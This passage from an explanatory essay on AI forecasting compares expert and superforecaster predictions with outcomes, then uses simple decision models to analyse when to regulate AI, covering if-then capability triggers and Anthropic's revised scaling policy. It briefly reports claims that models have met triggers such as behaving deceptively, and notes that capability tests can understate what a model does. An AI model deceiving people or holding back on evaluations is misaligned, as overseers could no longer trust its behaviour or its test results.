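The Forecasting Research Institute broadly agrees with him about its experts. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. The experts' forecasts from this spring may repeat the mistake. They expected the 80% horizon to grow from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by December, doubling about every seven months. But they didn't expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, which implies a doubling only about once every three years after December. They may have had a particular obstacle in mind, but METR's past data show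 no such slowdown.

### How fast reality has followed *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded the predictions in *AI 2027*, a scenario they co-wrote. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that the quantities it measured were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70% to 90%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 had come true on time.

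The pace gives a simple way to move the scenario's dates:

months from publication = months in the scenario ÷ pace

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI going from fully automated coding in January 2027 to superintelligence in December 2027, 21 and 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the two milestones would come in December 2027 and May 2029. At 90%, they would come in March 2027 and spring 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push the dates later, before counting any help from AI.

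Grouping the predictions by category gave a grade of 58% to 66% in February, while averaging them all without grouping gave 75%. To their credit, they preferred the lower result. Revenue grew much faster than the scenario predicted. Todd notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Still, a pace below 100% means that *AI 2027* was too fast overall. Company leaders were therefore not alone in their optimism.

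### Predictions that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September. One came true, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too early:

- Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
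- Sam Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. Companies did use agents in 2025, so whether Altman was right depends on what "joining the workforce" means. Amodei's forecast is a fair test of Todd's rule. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, 14 months later. For his own company, Amodei was close on the percentage and less than a year late, but he was further off for programmers in general.

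The ledger covers the best-known predictions, and cautious forecasts rarely become well known. Its one success in five therefore doesn't show how accurate forecasters are in general.

People who expect gradual change have made risky predictions too. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better than trained people at political forecasting. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. An FRI analysis in July suggested that AI had drawn level with superforecasters. The prediction ruled out only a meaningful AI advantage, so it still stands, but narrowly.

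### What the record can show

Eighteen months of results are little help in judging forecasts for 2050. The evidence for superforecasters' skill also covers short periods. In a 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers, superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead. That doesn't show they can reliably judge events 25 years ahead, in a field with no close precedent.

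The misses aren't independent either. Todd says he didn't know in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. If others did the same, one mistake about the trend could explain most of their errors on mathematics and programming.

Benchmark scores are also easy to collect, and they come mostly from fields where AI improves fastest. Forecasters' record on economic measures is more mixed. FRI's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd says that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the result was 5.7%. But most were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. Revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but not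 how much more they produce with it.

In Epoch AI's scoring, forecasters who expected machines to surpass people by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, so comparing their accuracy does not settle the argument. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and disagree completely about what the scores mean for jobs or for control of AI.

AI Impacts' median long-range forecast moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked almost the same questions as the previous survey, so new wording can't explain the jump between 2022 and 2023. But forecasts have not moved steadily earlier, since the experts surveyed more than a decade ago for Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) already gave even odds of human-level AI around 2040 to 2050.

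Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 forecast shows that a sound method can still give a doubtful date. She estimated how much computing power AGI would need and how quickly developers could obtain it, and arrived at a date centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises her assumptions but argues that the date is no longer plausible, and Cotra had moved it to 2040 by 2022. Her revised date and the article's criticism are also forecasts, because AGI as she defines it hasn't arrived.

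### Who gains from a forecast

AI companies gain attention and investment when people think AI will soon transform the world. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes The Economist's remark that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing". Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But the leaders see unreleased models, so better information may explain some of that difference.

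Forecasts from safety groups may not be independent of one another. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small world in which many of the most alarmed people know one another. Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano. When several of these people move up their forecast dates in the same month, they may be reacting to one report and to each other, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view separately. Many also built careers on the belief that AI would become dangerous, and the AI Futures Project grades its own predictions.

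Sceptics have reputations to protect too. Todd recalls that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted AI's rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025. Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt invests in AI companies and had an obvious reason to be optimistic, but he came much closer than Marcus. The researchers who told AI Impacts to expect such results around 2054 had less to gain from their forecast, but they were wrong by almost three decades if OpenAI's proof holds up.

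## Whether to regulate before the pace is known

Forecasters' past results can't show how fast AI will advance over the next five years, so legislators have to decide whether to regulate without knowing the pace. They can still work out how likely fast progress has to be for the benefits of early rules to outweigh their drawbacks.

### The break-even probability

Suppose that legislators can pass rules now or later, and that progress turns out either slow or fast.

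| | Progress is slow | Progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules now** | C, the cost of needless rules | 0 |
| **Rules later** | 0 | L, the loss from acting late |

Each zero marks the better choice for that kind of progress, so C and L measure how much worse the other choice is. If p is the probability of fast progress:

expected cost of rules now = (1 − p) × C

expected cost of rules later = p × L

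Rules now are the better choice when:

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If acting late would do 20 times as much harm (L = 20) as needless rules (C = 1), legislators should act once the chance of fast progress exceeds about 5%. If both mistakes would do equal harm (L = C = 1), the chance has to exceed 50%.

A legislator can therefore doubt that progress will be fast and still vote for early rules. In the pilot survey described earlier, the median expert gave rapid acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. If "fast" means rapid acceleration, both should want rules now when the ratio of L to C is 20 to 1 and wait when it is 1 to 1, so the ratio matters more here than the difference between their forecasts.

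Nobody knows that ratio. C includes compliance costs that nobody has measured and useful products that never appear. L is even harder to estimate because it depends on harm that hasn't happened, and it includes only the harm that early rules would prevent. If late rules would allow damage of 20 but early ones would prevent only a quarter of it, L is 5 and the break-even probability rises to 17%.

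Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, the other 5% would justify its cost a thousand times over. This implies that a successful measure is worth 20,000 times its cost, so it would break even with about a 0.005% chance of success. Almost any policy, including a ban, would pass that test. Winter and Bullock avoid this conclusion by applying the argument only to public money and political effort. They count delays to innovation separately because they aren't convinced that AI's potential harms are larger than its potential benefits.

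### What a year of waiting is worth

Legislators can wait a year and decide with better information, or pass a law now and repeal it later. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open.

In the next table, the chance of fast progress is 40%, and everyone will know after a year whether progress is fast. All the costs are invented.

| Choice | Cost if slow | Cost if fast | Expected cost |
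|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rules now | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| No rules until it is too late | 0 | 20 | 8 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Rules now, repealed after a year if needless | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |

Permanent rules are better than indefinite delay, but waiting a year is better than either. Rules that Congress will reliably repeal if they prove needless are better still, with an expected loss of 0.6. If there is an even chance that Congress leaves needless rules in place, that loss rises to 3.3, and waiting a year becomes the better choice. The two options are equally good when the chance that Congress fails to repeal needless rules is about one in four.

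Bad laws can last a long time. *The negative feedback loop that could “doom” AI* cites the National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. The essay argues that the law's drag on the economy was obvious almost from the start, yet legislators made little effort to improve it for decades. Colorado's legislature, by contrast, replaced its AI law before it took effect.

Congress also struggles to pass laws. It enacted only 27 in 2023, according to Winter and Bullock, so planning to wait a year before acting may mean waiting several. An expiry date would end needless rules unless Congress voted to keep them, but it would also let useful rules lapse if Congress was deadlocked.

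Technologies become entrenched too. David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* described the problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course but can't foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive. Open-weight models are an extreme case, because a developer can't recall the weights after publishing them, and before then nobody fully knows what the model can do.

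### Learning by waiting and learning by using

How much people learn during a delay depends on how they learn about the danger. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a technology that raises economic growth but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some industries using the technology can't go back to the old technology. In the model, each year without a disaster makes one look less likely, so the best policy is to adopt the technology gradually.

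They also found that if the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly. This is partly because a more capable technology does more damage when something goes wrong. Rapid growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of them. In their example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

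Those dates depend on guesses. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, an average wait of 20 years. After t years without one, the odds are:

odds of a disaster = (0.2 ÷ 0.8) × e^(−t ÷ 20)

After five quiet years, the probability has fallen only from 20% to about 16%. On these assumptions, a government that waited until 2031 and saw nothing go wrong would have learned little.

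The model describes how industries adopt a technology, so it is a weak guide to how fast a laboratory should train new AI models. It better supports a policy that Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, which bars the technology from the most dangerous uses for a set time and allows the others. They acknowledge that estimates of the costs and benefits are hugely uncertain, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

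In their model, people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms appear only through use. Suppose that in each of two periods AI brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, damage of 4. If nobody can learn whether it is harmful, society should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If one period of full use would reveal whether AI is harmful, and society could then stop, the limit rises to 40%, ignoring discounting. If society cannot undo adoption, it should adopt fully at once only if the chance of harm is below about 14%, and start more slowly above that.

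Whether delay is wise depends on how people learn and whether they can reverse course. Researchers learned something about swarms of agents from the attack on Hugging Face that they would not have learned by waiting. But learning from use requires somebody to notice the harm and report it. In Gans's model, a lack of bad news makes AI look safer. If companies can keep incidents to themselves, a lack of bad news is much weaker evidence of safety, so anyone who wants quick adoption in order to learn from it has a good reason to support compulsory incident reports.

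Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both kinds of learning. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't scale back down. The company may know more than the regulator or care less about harm to others. They show that society gets the best worst-case result from an adaptive speed limit, a cap on each period's growth that changes with new evidence. A regulator would also have no reason to abandon this limit later.

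This supports a waiting period whose length an agency could change, as Amodei proposes, but not his figure of 60 to 90 days. The model includes only one company, so it doesn't cover what happens if a foreign rival ignores the limit.

### Which rules depend on the forecast

Governments also need time to learn how to regulate. Winter and Bullock point out that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing take years, and that companies can pay experts far more than governments can. If an agency needs three years to become competent, starting in 2029 instead of 2027 means it will be ready in 2032 instead of 2030. An opinion article in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick makes the same argument and accepts that the faster forecasts may be wrong.

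An agency may also have many decisions to make at once, and it would handle them badly if it were still hiring. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, with several hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession.

The measures under discussion differ greatly in what they would cost if such a period never came.

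| Measure | Cost if progress is slow | Loss from adopting it late |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Staff time, and reports of little interest | Records of early failures |
| Whistleblower protection | Some frivolous lawsuits and leaked trade secrets | Warnings from employees |
| Government expertise | Salaries and equipment | The years it takes to build |
| Outside audits | Fees, and the work of protecting company secrets | Practice on less dangerous models |
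| Licences before release | Delays to harmless products | The chance to stop a dangerous release |
| Caps on training or speed | Delayed benefits from better models | Time to develop safeguards |
| A pause or a broad ban | Those benefits, for as long as it lasts | Possibly control over AI |

Under the break-even formula, someone who puts the chance of fast progress at 10% should support a rule if the loss from adopting it late (L) would be more than nine times the loss from adopting it needlessly. The first four measures could pass that test even if L is modest. The last three need either a much larger L or a higher chance of fast progress.

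Reporting can take companies very little work. The Biden administration proposed a rule that, by Winter and Bullock's account, would have required about five companies to send the Commerce Department an email every few months. The companies suggested changes but didn't object to the basic idea. The government dropped the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

A narrow ban on superintelligence is harder to classify. If nobody could build such a system for decades, banning it would have little downside in the meantime. The bill from Sanders and Casar would have a larger downside, because it would also pause the training of today's models.

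### Whether cheap rules stay cheap

Opponents fear that a small rule will lead to bigger ones. Winter and Bullock describe this as the worry that regulators, once given a hammer, will imagine nails. In testimony to a House committee, Thierer quoted the view that even paperwork favours powerful companies, because they have the resources to handle it.

Recent history partly supports the opponents. Anthropic asked for transparency first and stricter law later, and Illinois added audits to duties much like New York's. Suppose a rule that costs 1 has a 20% chance of growing into one that costs 10, even though progress is slow. Its expected cost is then 2.8. If L, the cost of late rules, is 20, the break-even probability of fast progress rises from 5% to about 12%. Someone who thinks late rules would be that costly could still support the rule while thinking fast progress fairly unlikely.

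Winter and Bullock reply that reporting, testing and hiring give officials information but no power to forbid anything, and that elected politicians can supervise the agency. They also think an unprepared government is more likely to regulate harshly and badly. The June directive against Anthropic's models supports their argument, since officials had no federal AI safety law to act under. A legislature could further limit the danger by requiring a new vote before an agency moves from collecting reports to licensing models.

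### Rules with a trigger

Conditional rules, like the capability triggers described earlier, let legislators agree on what to do without agreeing on when it will be needed. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a rule, if a model has capability X, the developer must delay it until safeguards Y are in place.

His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction. A developer could release it only if determined users would reliably fail to get that help, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that couldn't meet these conditions should not keep the model.

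Someone who thinks such a model will never exist could still vote for the rule, expecting it to require little more than tests. A trigger also partly addresses Londono's complaint that an administration that panics at every advance in AI has no real policy, because companies would know beforehand which advances mattered and what would follow.

Legislators still need a forecast to decide where to set the trigger. If safeguards take a year to build and the measured ability doubles every four months, the ability will grow eightfold while they are being built, so the trigger must be at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If the ability doubles once a year, the trigger can be at half the dangerous level. The Carnegie Endowment paper recommends leaving such a buffer between the trigger and the dangerous level, and people who expect faster progress will want a larger one.

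Weak tests are another problem. The ideal experiment would be to give novices an AI model and see whether they could produce and release a real weapon, but nobody can run it safely. Researchers can use harmless substitutes in a laboratory, but these trials are slow and expensive. Most tests just ask the model questions. A poor score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model to perform at its best. A good score is harder to interpret, because the model may have memorised similar questions, and answering them is much easier than helping someone do the work.

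Anthropic found the thresholds in its scaling policy "far more ambiguous than anticipated", according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the company's reasons for rewriting that policy. Its models easily passed the available biology tests, but the company didn't have enough evidence to make a strong public case that the risk was high.

A conditional law therefore has to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive. If the safeguards apply by default, developers will bear the cost of applying them to some harmless models, but otherwise some dangerous models may be released without them. Legislators choosing between these defaults are again weighing C against L.

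The capability may also arrive before anyone has a working safeguard. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this has already happened. It describes triggers people might have written in 2020, such as AI behaving deceptively, and says that models have since met or nearly met them all. The post concludes that companies should pause, because nobody knows which safeguards would be adequate. Triggers are easy to choose in hindsight, and the 2020 ones might have been too sensitive. But if they had been written into law, legislators would have had to defend any decision to relax them.

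Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause, and the current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out capability thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain promises it won't fulfill, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

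In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky wrote that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation, but that there had been too little political will for that. A critic thought AI safety groups should have asked governments to slow development directly. Karnofsky replied that support for a pause had been even weaker.

A statute would stop companies from rewriting the condition, but it wouldn't bind foreign rivals. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes a treaty that would take effect when a model showed a red-line capability. The objection is that countries would race right up to the red line and hope they could stop there. A large buffer and inspections before the trigger would reduce that danger, but countries would have to agree on them while the capability still seemed distant.

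### What would change each side's policy

Supporters of binding rules now could still favour mandatory incident reports if AI progress slowed, because reporting imposes little burden. They would drop that support only if they came to believe that the reporting rules prevent very little harm, or that agencies will almost always expand them and legislatures will almost never repeal them. Their case for licences depends more on how fast AI is expected to advance. A clear plateau in capabilities would remove much of that case, while repeated failures to have safeguards ready in time would be a reason to support a pause instead.

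Those who want to slow or stop development could change their policy if they came to believe that safety methods will keep up with more capable models, that the extra time would achieve little, or that restraint by careful developers would hand control to reckless ones. Amodei has already changed his mind in the other direction.

Faster progress alone wouldn't persuade many supporters of light regulation to back early regulation. Trump and Zuckerberg, for example, both expect AI to become enormously capable, although Winter and Bullock say the case for leaving AI to the market usually depends on doubt about its future capabilities. Supporters of light regulation would also have to believe that regulating late could allow irreversible harm, and that existing law and voluntary agreements couldn't prevent it. They might also accept a modest law if they thought the alternative was a much harsher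 one, passed in a hurry after a disaster.

People who expect gradual change could keep their economic forecast and still favour a stricter policy. They would have to believe that AI can do great harm before most organisations adopt it, and that hospitals and other likely targets can't strengthen their defences in time. They might also treat AI research as an exception to slow diffusion, as Narayanan has begun to do with self-improvement.
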